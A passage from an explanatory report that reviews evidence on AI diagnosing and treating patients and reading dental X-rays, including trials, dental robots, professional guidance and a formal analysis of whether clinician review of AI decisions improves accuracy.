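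Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic doctors' about equally. However, the doctors had not worked independently of AMIE, because they received its transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit. In 57% of the surveys from doctors who had a chance to read this material, they said it had definitely or probably affected what they did.

The 90% figure has a related weakness. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis counted as correct was a clinician's opinion, and that clinician had often seen AMIE's list. However, AMIE was at a disadvantage because it couldn't examine the patients, while the clinic's doctors could.

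A practice that let AI diagnose alone would want it to pass doubtful cases to a clinician. AMIE's estimates of its uncertainty might not help much, because they fell by a similar amount during a conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, mostly from one university hospital system. Of those who answered, 67.4% would not permit AI to prescribe unless it stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level.

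Microsoft researchers gave AI harder cases and also had it choose which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step exercises. The AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, and a separate program with the full case file answers each request. The researchers add up the cost of the visits and tests. Their system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests.

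In one configuration, the orchestrator got 79.9% of the cases right at an average cost of $2,396. Twenty-one British and American physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 19.9% right at an average cost of $2,963. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those than on the full set.

The comparison exaggerates the physicians' disadvantage. Microsoft barred them from using search engines and other outside sources, partly because the published answers are online. The physicians were all generalists, who would normally refer these patients to a specialist. No patient in the set was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the comparison can't measure how often the orchestrator would order unnecessary invasive tests for healthy or mildly ill people.

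The exercise is more informative about choosing tests. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the orchestrator, suspected a reaction to an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

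In a study with real patients in Boston, physicians rated AMIE's plans for tests, treatment and follow-up as less practical and less cost-effective than the clinic doctors' plans, but found no significant difference in safety.

### Choosing treatment

AMIE's treatment plans never reached a patient, because the researchers only stored them for rating. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, tested AI during real treatment, but as decision support. It compared 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, some with clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult and some with clinicians who did not. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record each time the clinician finished a part of it. Green meant no concern, yellow meant an optional comment, and red meant a warning that the clinician had to read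 before continuing. One red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Independent physicians then reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history taking, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But the reviewers saw only written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to fill in missing details may improve the record more than the care. It's less clear that patients benefited. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so the calls could have missed a real benefit.

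Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Judging from the published figures, reviewers judged that about a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. A practice that makes fewer errors would have less to gain from the tool. The study didn't measure how GPT-4o would perform alone, because the clinicians made every final decision. OpenAI employees co-wrote the study.

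A transplant centre in Tianjin, China, gave an algorithm more authority. Its model, daGOAT, predicts which patients will develop severe graft-versus-host disease after a transplant of blood stem cells, so that they can receive a preventive drug. In this disease, the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. According to *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, the model calculates a risk score by adding a fixed contribution from the patient's characteristics around the time of the transplant to a contribution from each measurement over the previous 14 days. The score therefore changes as new results arrive. For a random pair of patients in earlier data, one who developed severe disease and one who didn't, the model gave the first patient the higher score about 78% of the time.

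*Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* reports a prospective trial in which daGOAT monitored more than 140 changing measurements and prescribed a drug. Most physicians and patients agreed to this, though they could modify or decline any prescription. LaRocco and colleagues know of no other published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, but "autonomous" overstates the independence of a system whose prescriptions a physician can veto. The ASCO Post's *using artificial intelligence to prescribe cancer drugs and perform other tasks* more modestly describes a prescribing AI as a partner that proposes a prescription for the oncologist to accept, change or reject.

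daGOAT's developers draw a limited conclusion from the trial. In *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, they call it a proof of concept, which suggests that doctors and patients can accept autonomous prescribing in this setting, and say that other settings need their own tests. A family doctor's office is a very different setting. Transplant patients have frequent blood tests, while a family doctor may have to rely on one from last spring.

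### Adjusting a dose between visits

The best evidence for AI making treatment decisions comes from follow-up care, after a clinician has made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin need frequent dose changes, but usually get them only at appointments three to six months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 32 patients to usual care or to a program on an Amazon smart speaker. The clinician first approved a starting dose, a target for morning blood sugar, and rules for changing the dose. Each day, the patient told the speaker their latest reading and how much insulin they had taken, and the program replied with dosing instructions.

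Patients who used the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. In usual care, fewer than half reached it during the 56-day trial. By the end, 13 of the 16 speaker users had their blood sugar under control, compared with four of 16 in usual care. Neither group had any severe episodes of low blood sugar. There were 11 milder episodes in the speaker group and 10 in usual care.

The trial was small and lasted only eight weeks, and the patients knew which treatment they were getting. The program probably did better mainly because it adjusted doses more often, an average of 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 in usual care. An older trial, *The Mobile Insulin Titration Intervention (MITI) for Insulin Adjustment*, supports this explanation. Patients texted their readings, and nurses called them with instructions. Within 12 weeks, 88% of patients in the program reached the right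 dose, compared with 37% in usual care. A practice with enough nursing time might therefore do about as well without AI.

The smart speaker followed fixed rules based on published guidelines, and Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design it to decide doses independently. One of them, Sharif Vakili, now runs UpDoc, whose insulin software uses a large language model. Because the trial tested a rule-based program, it offers only indirect support for UpDoc's software.

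Software that adapts its own dosing advice has a weaker record. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial in which people with type 1 diabetes each used both an adaptive insulin calculator and an ordinary one, for 12 weeks apiece. The adaptive calculator controlled blood sugar no better among the 33 people analyzed. Participants accepted 78.7% of the mealtime doses it recommended, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, so mistrust may partly explain the result.

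### How AI advice goes wrong

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no physician watching, as the Boston patients did, and no rules approved by their own clinician, as the insulin patients did. In a randomised experiment led by the University of Oxford and published in 2026, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the chatbots were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from a mixture of good and bad ones.

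Chatbots can give poor advice even when they have all the facts. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on cases written by clinicians. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. This mistake resembles the case of the caller with a swollen jaw, because it delays care and may falsely reassure the patient.

When AI gives harmful medical advice, the problem is often something it left out. The NOHARM benchmark tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. The models' advice carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A patient or a busy clinician can easily miss an omission because everything the advice does include may be correct. The best models still scored higher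 on safety than generalist physicians did.

Language models can also be misled by false information in a case. In another Mount Sinai experiment, researchers added one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist, to each of 300 short cases. Six language models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their responses, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling the models to be careful reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Invented tests are rare in practice, but medical records do contain old errors. A prescriber in LaRocco and colleagues' survey had low confidence in autonomous decisions based on records alone, because records are often incomplete or out of date.

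### Why a test case is easier than a patient

Many of the most impressive results come from case vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient. The person who writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter. If it mentions that a woman with a cough keeps parrots, most doctors and language models will consider psittacosis, a lung infection people catch from birds. In a practice, somebody would first have to think of asking her about pets.

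Microsoft's exercises removed some of this help by making the AI ask its own questions. But the program that answered had the full case file and would not lie. It reported the hand sanitiser as soon as the orchestrator asked, whereas a real patient might have been too ashamed to. Patients may also book an appointment for one problem and want to talk about another. This happened with two people who started a conversation with AMIE in Boston. One was concerned about pregnancy and the other about mental health, so the researchers excluded both from the study.

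A vignette also includes examination results. When it describes an abdomen as soft and painless, a clinician has already pressed on it and interpreted what they felt. An AI that reads the description benefits from that work, which nobody would do in a practice without clinicians.

Rare dangers are the hardest to measure. If one in 200 patients with a cough had lung cancer, a program that always answered "infection" could be right 99.5% of the time and miss every cancer. Small trials can't rule out such dangers. Even if 100 conversations pass without a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could be as high as 3% by the usual statistical standard. The Boston clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the AMIE study, so a 3% rate would have meant more than 40 dangerous conversations if all those patients had used AMIE. For the 16 patients who used the insulin speaker, the same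 calculation rules out only rates above about 17%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious problem.

How researchers score the answers can widen the gap. At Penda, physicians found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, but the reduction was 22% when Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade the visits. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which models' scores dropped significantly after researchers removed familiar patterns from the questions. They also cite an analysis of AI agent evaluations, only 5% of which looked at how a system behaved over a long period, although a practice would use it for years.

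### What newer models have changed

Developers have since released successors to all the language models in these studies, and scores on written cases go out of date fastest. In Microsoft's exercises, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases, while o3, released less than a year later, solved 78.6%. With o3, the panel of five simulated doctors no longer improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, except in an expensive version that combined several panels. A stronger model alone therefore achieved most of the accuracy that Microsoft had gained by organising a weaker one into a panel, although using the panel with o3 still saved money on tests.

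Researchers have also made the simulations more realistic. In 2026, an agent called MIRA took histories, ordered tests and planned treatment in a simulated hospital record system. Like the orchestrator, MIRA did not treat real patients, but its cases were based on them, and it diagnosed those cases more accurately than physicians did.

It is harder to say whether newer models would still fail in these ways. The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and a chatbot that asked better questions might get more information from them. But ChatGPT Health was a new product in 2026 when it underestimated half of the emergencies. The insulin trial depends least on the model because its program used fixed rules. A more capable AI also would not make a trial of 32 patients more conclusive.

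### Where AI could act alone

Evidence from real patients supports autonomous AI for two tasks: screening eye photographs for diabetic damage, and adjusting once-daily insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes within rules a clinician has approved. The evidence for autonomous prescribing by daGOAT comes close, but physicians could veto its prescriptions. AMIE's history taking is promising for adults whom staff have already judged not to need emergency care, though a physician watched every conversation.

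None of these studies let AI diagnose a new complaint and treat it without a clinician. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, has compared its AI with clinicians in 500 cases, but clinicians treated those patients. This limitation matters less if a reviewing doctor reliably catches the AI's mistakes, which is a separate question.

Eye screening and insulin adjustment are unusually well-defined tasks. The patient is already known to have diabetes, and the software receives a photograph or a number and chooses from a few possible responses. With insulin, the next morning's reading also shows whether the last dose was too high. The woman with a cough has no diagnosis yet and could have any of dozens of conditions, and a wrong decision might not show for months.

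Nayak and colleagues suggest that the same approach could manage high blood pressure and heart failure. Those treatments would need their own trials, since some of the drugs can damage the kidneys without causing symptoms at first. Even the insulin rules have limits. If a patient's blood sugar keeps falling after each dose reduction, the program can reduce the dose again, but a clinician would need to find out whether the patient's kidneys are failing or the patient has stopped eating.

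## Dentistry: reading images, planning treatment and working by hand

The most developed clinical AI in dentistry reads X-rays. But a dentist who finds decay still has to decide whether to treat it and, if so, treat it by hand. There is much less evidence that AI can do either.

### How software marks decay and bone loss

Dentists look for decay between the back teeth on bitewings, small radiographs that show the upper and lower teeth together. Decayed areas have lost mineral, so they let more X-rays through and look darker. The program Overjet Caries Assist finds these areas in several steps, according to its clearance documents (FDA, 2023). It first checks the type of radiograph. One model then traces and numbers each tooth, while a group of three models traces the dark areas that look like decay. The program overlays the two sets of outlines, assigns each dark area to a tooth and shows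 the result to the dentist, who can hide, edit or add marks.

A tooth that Overjet's program leaves unmarked may still have decay. The developers trained the program not to mark decay where neighbouring teeth overlap heavily on the image, because doing so would produce too many false findings.

Such programs measure bone loss as the distance the bone has receded from its normal level near the top of the root. Smile Dx reports bone levels in millimetres and as a percentage, according to the FDA record that Innolitics reproduces. Overjet says its bone-level tool is accurate to within 0.35 mm. These measurements save time, but they record damage that gum disease has already done. A hygienist or dentist still has to probe the gums and check for bleeding to find out whether the disease is active.

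The FDA cleared Overjet Caries Assist to help dentists, not to diagnose. Only licensed dentists should use it, on patients aged 12 or over with permanent teeth, and it should not be the "sole decision-making tool for diagnosis or treatment". Smile Dx has a similar restriction. A practice that planned treatment from either product's marks without a dentist's review would be using that product outside its clearance. The FDA has also cleared Overjet Charting Assist, which identifies teeth and existing dental work. This is closer to record-keeping, but a charting error could still mislead a dentist.

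### Whether dentists read better with software

Researchers measure a reader's accuracy by sensitivity, the share of decayed surfaces that the reader marks, and specificity, the share of sound surfaces that the reader leaves unmarked. Neither number means much alone, because a program that marked every surface would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity.

Several studies have compared dentists' readings with and without AI. For its FDA application, Overjet tested 14 dentists on bitewings and another 14 on close-up images of whole teeth. *The ADEPT study* randomly assigned 23 dentists to work with or without the AssistDent program as they checked 24 bitewings for decay confined to the enamel, the tooth's hard outer layer. In a German trial led by Sarah Mertens, dentists read ten bitewings with the dentalXrai Pro program and ten without it, according to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists'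 ability to detect caries*.

*Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* used 402 panoramic images, which show both jaws at once. Twelve of its 15 readers had no more than three years' experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists in Amsterdam. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, Pul, Tichy and colleagues asked 30 dentists to find dark areas at the tips of roots, which can be signs of infection. The figures for ADEPT and the Mertens trial come from a review of this research, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* (Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues, 2026).

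| Study | Target | Sensitivity without AI, then with it | Specificity without AI, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overjet's test for the FDA | Decay on bitewings | 64.6%, 78.5% | 99.0%, 98.6% |
| *The ADEPT study* | Enamel decay between teeth | 44.3%, 75.8% | 96.3%, 85.4% |
| Mertens trial | Decay between teeth | 72%, 81% | No significant difference |
| *Multicentre Evaluation* | Decay on panoramic images | 67.4%, 82.4% | 97.2%, 97.4% |
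| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues, general dentists | Early decay between teeth | 72%, 64% | 92%, 97% |
| Pul and colleagues | Dark areas at root tips | 46.0%, 45.8% | 95.7%, 98.0% |

In the first four studies, dentists found more decay with AI. But in ADEPT, they also marked about 15% of sound surfaces as decayed, compared with 4% without AI.

The general dentists in Amsterdam found less decay with the software than without it. The program, a later version of dentalXrai Pro, found only 55% of the decayed surfaces by itself but almost never marked a sound surface as decayed, and the dentists' readings moved towards the same pattern. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also felt more confident with AI, even when they were wrong. The study had few dentists, and all of them read the images without AI first, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. It still suggests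 that dentists who use a program can start to miss the same decay it misses.

Software has particular trouble with decay next to old fillings. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems for Secondary Caries on Bitewings*, Chaves and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs on 885 filled surfaces. The programs detected 33% to 49% of the decay (sensitivity) and correctly cleared at least 96% of the surfaces without it (specificity). Chaves and colleagues call this pattern "conservative" and say it helps prevent overtreatment. Paritosh Katyal, a reviewer who works for a company that sells dental voice software, objects to the word because the programs were missing real disease. The five commercial programs found only 27 to 51 of the 103 lesions that had reached the dentine, the softer layer under the enamel. Katyal's description seems fairer, since many dentists would want to treat decay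 that deep.

The wider evidence is poor. Chaple Gil and colleagues rated all 28 studies in their review at high risk of bias, and only five had tested software on data from an independent source. The sensitivity of AI alone ranged from 36% to 94%. The review found two controlled trials of dentists using AI, but neither followed patients to see whether their teeth did better. The review also has a serious weakness, because the team used automatic rules to discard about 130,000 of its 137,000 search results and kept no sample of them to check for mistakes.

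### A thousand tooth surfaces

Even accurate software can produce more false findings than true ones when most teeth are healthy. If a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 tooth surfaces, 50 of which are decayed, it will correctly flag 45 decayed surfaces and wrongly flag 95 healthy ones. These accuracy figures are realistic, as *From remote screening to precision prevention* cites a trial in which software reached 88% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

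| | Decayed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not marked | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The program classifies 900 of the 1,000 surfaces correctly, but only 45 of its 140 marks, or 32%, are correct. Sound surfaces outnumber decayed ones by 19 to one, so wrongly marking 10% of them produces more marks than correctly marking 90% of the decayed ones.

If the practice filled every marked surface, it would drill into 95 sound surfaces and leave five decayed ones untreated. Drilled enamel doesn't grow back, and fillings eventually need replacing, often with larger ones. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software* therefore argues that specificity matters more than sensitivity in detecting decay. That is sensible for early decay, which a dentist can usually watch for a while, but less so for a deep lesion approaching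 the nerve.

Some programs do better than this example. Overjet reported 76.6% sensitivity and 99.1% specificity for its program alone on bitewings. At that accuracy, the same 1,000 surfaces would produce about 38 true marks and nine false ones. In *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*, another program, Diagnocat, had a specificity of 94.3%, and 64.7% of its marks were correct. But about one surface in eight in that test was decayed. If only one in 20 had been, about 40% of the marks would have been correct.

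Even when a mark is true, the decay often doesn't need a filling. In Amsterdam, a panel of three experienced radiologists would have monitored 91% of the enamel lesions and filled 2%. They would have filled 27% of all the decayed surfaces. At that rate, about 12 of the 45 true marks in the example would need a filling. The Amsterdam researchers chose images with early decay, so the share that needs filling is probably higher in an ordinary practice.

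A dentist therefore needs more than the radiograph. Early decay with an intact surface can stop or partly reharden with fluoride and better cleaning, and a bitewing often can't show whether the surface has broken. The dentist can dry the tooth and look at it, ask whether it hurts, and consider the patient's diet and past decay. Earlier images are especially useful, because a faint shadow that hasn't changed in four years probably needs no drilling, while one that has doubled in size since last year may well need it.

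If this further check were also 90% sensitive and 90% specific, and its errors were independent of the software's, about 50 of the 140 marks would remain, and roughly 40 of those would be correct. A dentist who only glances at the same image again won't get that improvement, especially if the coloured outline has already influenced her.

### Why there may be no single right plan

In 1997, the journalist William Ecenbarger visited 50 American dentists for Reader's Digest, and their estimates for treating the same mouth ranged from about $500 to nearly $30,000. Greed may explain some of the difference, but honest dentists also differ in how long they will watch a lesion and how much risk they accept. The Amsterdam panel recommended filling 2% of enamel lesions, while dentists working without AI in the Mertens trial chose invasive treatment for 17% of theirs, although the two groups saw different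 images.

This disagreement makes it hard to train or test software. *Developing the Benchmark* notes that AI for cancer imaging can learn from tissue that a pathologist has examined under a microscope. Researchers can't cut open a living patient's tooth to check for decay, so they usually rely on a panel of experts, and the software's "accuracy" partly measures how well it agrees with that panel. Pul and colleagues had a better standard, three-dimensional scans of the same patients, but a scan can't show which treatment is best.

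No lab test can show which treatment plan is best, because that depends on how the teeth fare over many years and on what the patient wants. One patient may prefer to have a doubtful tooth removed, while another would pay for a root canal and a crown to keep it. A program that learned from past treatment plans would copy the habits of the dentists who wrote them, including any tendency to overtreat. If two practices used the same program, their plans might become more alike without improving.

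A fairer test would follow patients and count the teeth they lost, the treatment they had and what it cost. Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022) approximated this in *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection* by using the results of a randomised trial to simulate patients' lifetimes. In the trial, dentists found more decay with AI but also treated it more invasively. With or without AI, the simulated patients kept their teeth for an average of 49 years, at an average cost of €330. Dental Tribune, reporting on a 2026 review of AI in treatment planning, says that AI's effect on plans and patient outcomes remains unclear.

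### Less overtreatment or more sales

Vendors and some researchers argue that AI will reduce overtreatment, while critics fear that practice owners will use it to sell more treatment. There is evidence for both views. In the Mertens trial, dentists chose invasive treatment for 24% of enamel lesions with AI and 17% without it, and for 66% of early dentine lesions with AI and 55% without it. In the trial by Pul and colleagues, AI cut false positives from 4.3% to 2.0% and shifted dentists towards more conservative treatment.

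Both trials used dentalXrai Pro, although Pul's team had a later version and looked for a different disease. Falk Schwendicke, who worked on both, co-founded the company that makes it. Their different results suggest that the effect depends on what the software marks. A program that finds many faint lesions gives dentists more to treat, while one that rarely marks sound teeth may help them avoid unnecessary root canals.

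An owner could exploit this through the software's settings. The version in Pul's trial had a high-sensitivity mode that dentists could turn on or off. If a chain's management controlled that mode, it could increase marks at every office without ordering anyone to drill. In the example of 1,000 surfaces, a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% would double the false marks from about 48 to 95. Dentists with production targets would have a reason to act on the extra marks.

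Dockins and colleagues mention imaging platforms that aim to improve "case acceptance", the share of proposed treatment that patients agree to. A coloured outline on a screen could persuade a patient to accept a filling they don't need. It can also help patients understand why they need treatment, or give them grounds to question a filling on a tooth the software left unmarked. None of the trials tested the software in a practice whose owner wanted to raise revenue, so this risk of unnecessary treatment is plausible but unproven. A practice could reduce it by letting its dentists control the settings and by comparing the number of fillings per patient before and after installing the software.

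Insurers use similar software but have the opposite incentive. Jurkovich and Zeller, in *Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, report that many dental insurers were reviewing or adopting imaging AI, which could help them spot duplicate claims, study dentists' treatment patterns and decide whether to approve treatment in advance. Overjet sells to both dentists and insurers. An insurer's software might flag a dentist who claims for crowns on teeth that appear sound, which could protect patients as well as the insurer's money.

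But an insurer usually has the radiograph without the examination findings. A cracked tooth can hurt badly and need a crown while looking normal on a bitewing, so software could wrongly recommend refusing the claim. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed clinician, not AI, make any refusal on grounds of medical necessity, including under dental plans. Insurers also have to consider fraud. *Trust, Technology, and Transformation*, by Bolanos, reports that speakers at a US Department of Veterans Affairs symposium in September 2026 warned that it is becoming difficult to tell real diagnostic images from AI-generated ones.

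### Treatment by hand

Before filling a lower molar, a dentist checks the patient's health and medicines, chooses an anaesthetic and places the needle close to a nerve she can't see. She makes sure the tip isn't in a blood vessel and injects slowly. Machines can already control the flow of the anaesthetic, but a clinician still guides the needle, tests whether the tooth is numb and decides what to do if it isn't.

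A dentist drilling out decay also has to adjust to what she finds. Decayed dentine is softer than sound dentine, and she feels the difference through her instruments. Near the nerve, she may leave some softened dentine in place to avoid exposing it. If the decay goes deeper than the radiograph suggested, the patient may need a root canal instead of a filling, and has to agree to the change.

Extractions are even less predictable. The dentist loosens the tooth by stretching the bone around it, adjusting her force as it moves. A root can snap, and she may have to cut the gum and remove bone to get it out. Removing an upper molar can leave an opening into the sinus. Software could show her beforehand that a root is curved or close to the sinus, but she would still have to control any bleeding herself.

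Sedation requires someone who can support the patient's breathing, because a drowsy patient can become unconscious. In 2013, the FDA approved Sedasys, a machine that automated part of sedation for healthy adults having colonoscopies. It gave the sedative and reduced or stopped the dose if it detected trouble, but an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the machine in 2016 after poor sales.

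Patients can also faint, choke, have a severe allergic reaction or go into cardiac arrest in the chair. Staff then have to clear the airway, inject adrenaline, give oxygen or start chest compressions within minutes. An AI agent could call an ambulance and read out the steps, but a practice without a dentist on site would still need trained people in the room with the legal authority to give emergency treatment.

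### What dental robots have done

Dental robots have made most progress with implants, the metal posts that replace missing tooth roots. Implants suit robots because the dentist can use a scan to plan the position, angle and depth of each hole, and the jawbone doesn't change shape during the operation. The FDA first cleared a dental surgery robot in 2017, according to Jurkovich and Zeller.

That robot was Yomi, made by the Miami company Neocis. A device attached to the patient lets Yomi track the jaw as it moves. The dentist holds the drill, and the robot's arm resists any movement away from the plan. In CBS News' *Miami company develops robot to take guesswork out of dental surgery*, Yomi stops a dentist's drill at the depth he has chosen. He makes the plan, operates and stays in command throughout.

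Neocis (2026) says that clinicians have drilled more than 100,000 implant holes with its Yomi robot and have completed the first cases with its successor, Yomi S. The number of patients is lower, because one person may need several implants. The figure shows that dentists are willing to use the robot, but not how often implants failed or whether dentists would have done worse without the robot.

In 2017, Chinese researchers had a robot place two implants in a woman in Xi'an without a dentist guiding the drill. The robot did not choose the treatment, and staff planned the operation, set up the robot and stayed in the room to watch.

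Perceptive, an American start-up, is trying to automate fillings and crowns. According to Superinteressante's *O robô dentista*, the company says its robot has completed a restoration on one human volunteer. A scanner that uses light instead of X-rays maps the tooth, and the robot adjusts when the patient's head moves. The robot stops as soon as its human operator releases a foot pedal. Perceptive claims an error of less than 0.05 mm and says the robot could fit a crown in 15 minutes, instead of two one-hour visits. When the article was published, the company still had to complete clinical trials and get the FDA's permission.

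A person can stop the robot with the pedal, but if it stops halfway through cutting a tooth, someone has to make the tooth safe and complete the restoration. Until the failure rate is known to be very low, a dentist should be in the building to do this, which limits how much labour the robot can save.

*Mini Robot Dentist Fits Inside Your Mouth To Precision Drill For Crowns* (Leong, 2026) reports that a team at the University of Basel presented a smaller prototype in July 2026, which prepares teeth for crowns from inside the mouth. Darth Sahara describes what appears to be the same robot. A custom bite block holds it in place, and motors outside the mouth drive it through flexible shafts. The robot has cut blanks of resin and dental ceramic, but not patients' teeth. Its average positioning error was 0.18 mm. That may be accurate enough for a crown, where the dentist deliberately removes a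 millimetre or more, but the average doesn't show how large the worst error was, and cutting blanks doesn't test the robot with bleeding, saliva or sudden movement by a patient.

Preparing a tooth for a crown is also easier to plan than removing decay, because the dentist can specify the final shape in advance. No one has shown that any of these robots can numb a patient, extract a broken tooth or deal with an emergency. For now, a practice could use one to make a dentist's work more precise or perhaps faster, but not to replace the dentist.

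### What the dental bodies say

Dental organisations generally accept AI as an aid and expect the dentist to stay responsible. The American Dental Association (ADA) has worked mainly on technical standards, including one from 2025 on collecting and labelling radiographs to test AI. In an overview the ADA published, Jurkovich and Zeller are enthusiastic about image analysis but write that applying AI's findings to an individual patient "relies on the clinician". This is their view, not formal ADA policy. In its 2025 white paper, the FDI World Dental Federation, which represents national dental associations, also holds that AI should support dentists, not replace them.

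Britain's General Dental Council, which registers dentists and other dental professionals, commissioned researchers at Queen Mary University of London to study AI in dental education. They reviewed 75 studies and reports and interviewed students, graduates, academics and council staff. Fitness to Practise News (2026) reports in *AI in dental education offers opportunities but safeguards needed, GDC-commissioned research finds* that the researchers concluded AI was less reliable in work such as radiography and should only support diagnosis there. They also said that future practitioners must remain accountable for clinical decisions and be able to check AI's output. *AI in dental education needs safeguards* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that they want the council to treat AI in education as a matter of patient safety. These recommendations cover training and do not set rules for dental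 practices.

Texas has a binding rule, set by the legislature rather than the state dental board. Since September 2025, dentists and other licensed practitioners there may use AI to help with diagnosis, such as software that outlines cavities, if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

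## Whether human review makes AI decisions safer

Many rules on medical AI rest on the argument that a clinician should approve each AI decision before it takes effect, because AI will sometimes be wrong and the clinician will notice. AI does make mistakes, and AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, ranked the final diagnosis first for only 56% of its patients in Boston. But experiments suggest that clinicians notice such mistakes less reliably than the argument assumes.

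### When a check adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision, but she can also overrule a right one. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Accuracy after review is then:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The left-hand term is the AI's correct answers that she leaves alone, and the right-hand term is the wrong answers she fixes. Suppose she corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her review raises accuracy to 84%. If it is right 90% of the time, her review lowers accuracy to 89.5%. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the better AI she has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Her review leaves accuracy unchanged when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 89%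 here.

| AI's accuracy alone | Accuracy after review | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Correct answers spoiled per 1,000 | How much worse a corrected error must be for review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.0% | 80 | 40 | 0.5 times |
| 90% | 89.5% | 40 | 45 | 1.1 times |
| 99% | 94.5% | 4 | 50 | 12 times |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 0.4 | 50 | 125 times |

The last column matters because some mistakes are more harmful than others. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer corrects 40 decisions and makes 45 correct ones wrong, a net loss of five. But if two of the 40 were prescriptions of penicillin for allergic patients, and most of the 45 led only to an extra blood test, most people would still want her to review the decisions. Review is worthwhile at that accuracy if the average error she corrects is just 1.1 times as harmful as the average error she introduces. At 99% accuracy, it would have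 to be 12 times as harmful. That is possible where the AI's rare mistakes can kill, but a reviewer can also make a serious mistake, such as cancelling an urgent referral.

The formula treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they can change. A doctor who has watched an AI get hundreds of cases right would probably overrule fewer than one in 20, so she would do less harm than the bottom rows of the table show. She would probably also check less carefully and catch fewer of the remaining errors. The table's values for *c* and *f* are only illustrative, and whether review makes decisions safer depends heavily on the real values.

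### How often clinicians catch the mistakes

The clearest estimate of *c* comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each shown with a suggested grade that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers graded only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

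These percentages are values of *c* for this task, so the 40% in the example is close to what the most experienced readers achieved. However, no real product was involved, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The AI was also wrong in 30% of cases, which probably made readers more suspicious than a good product would.

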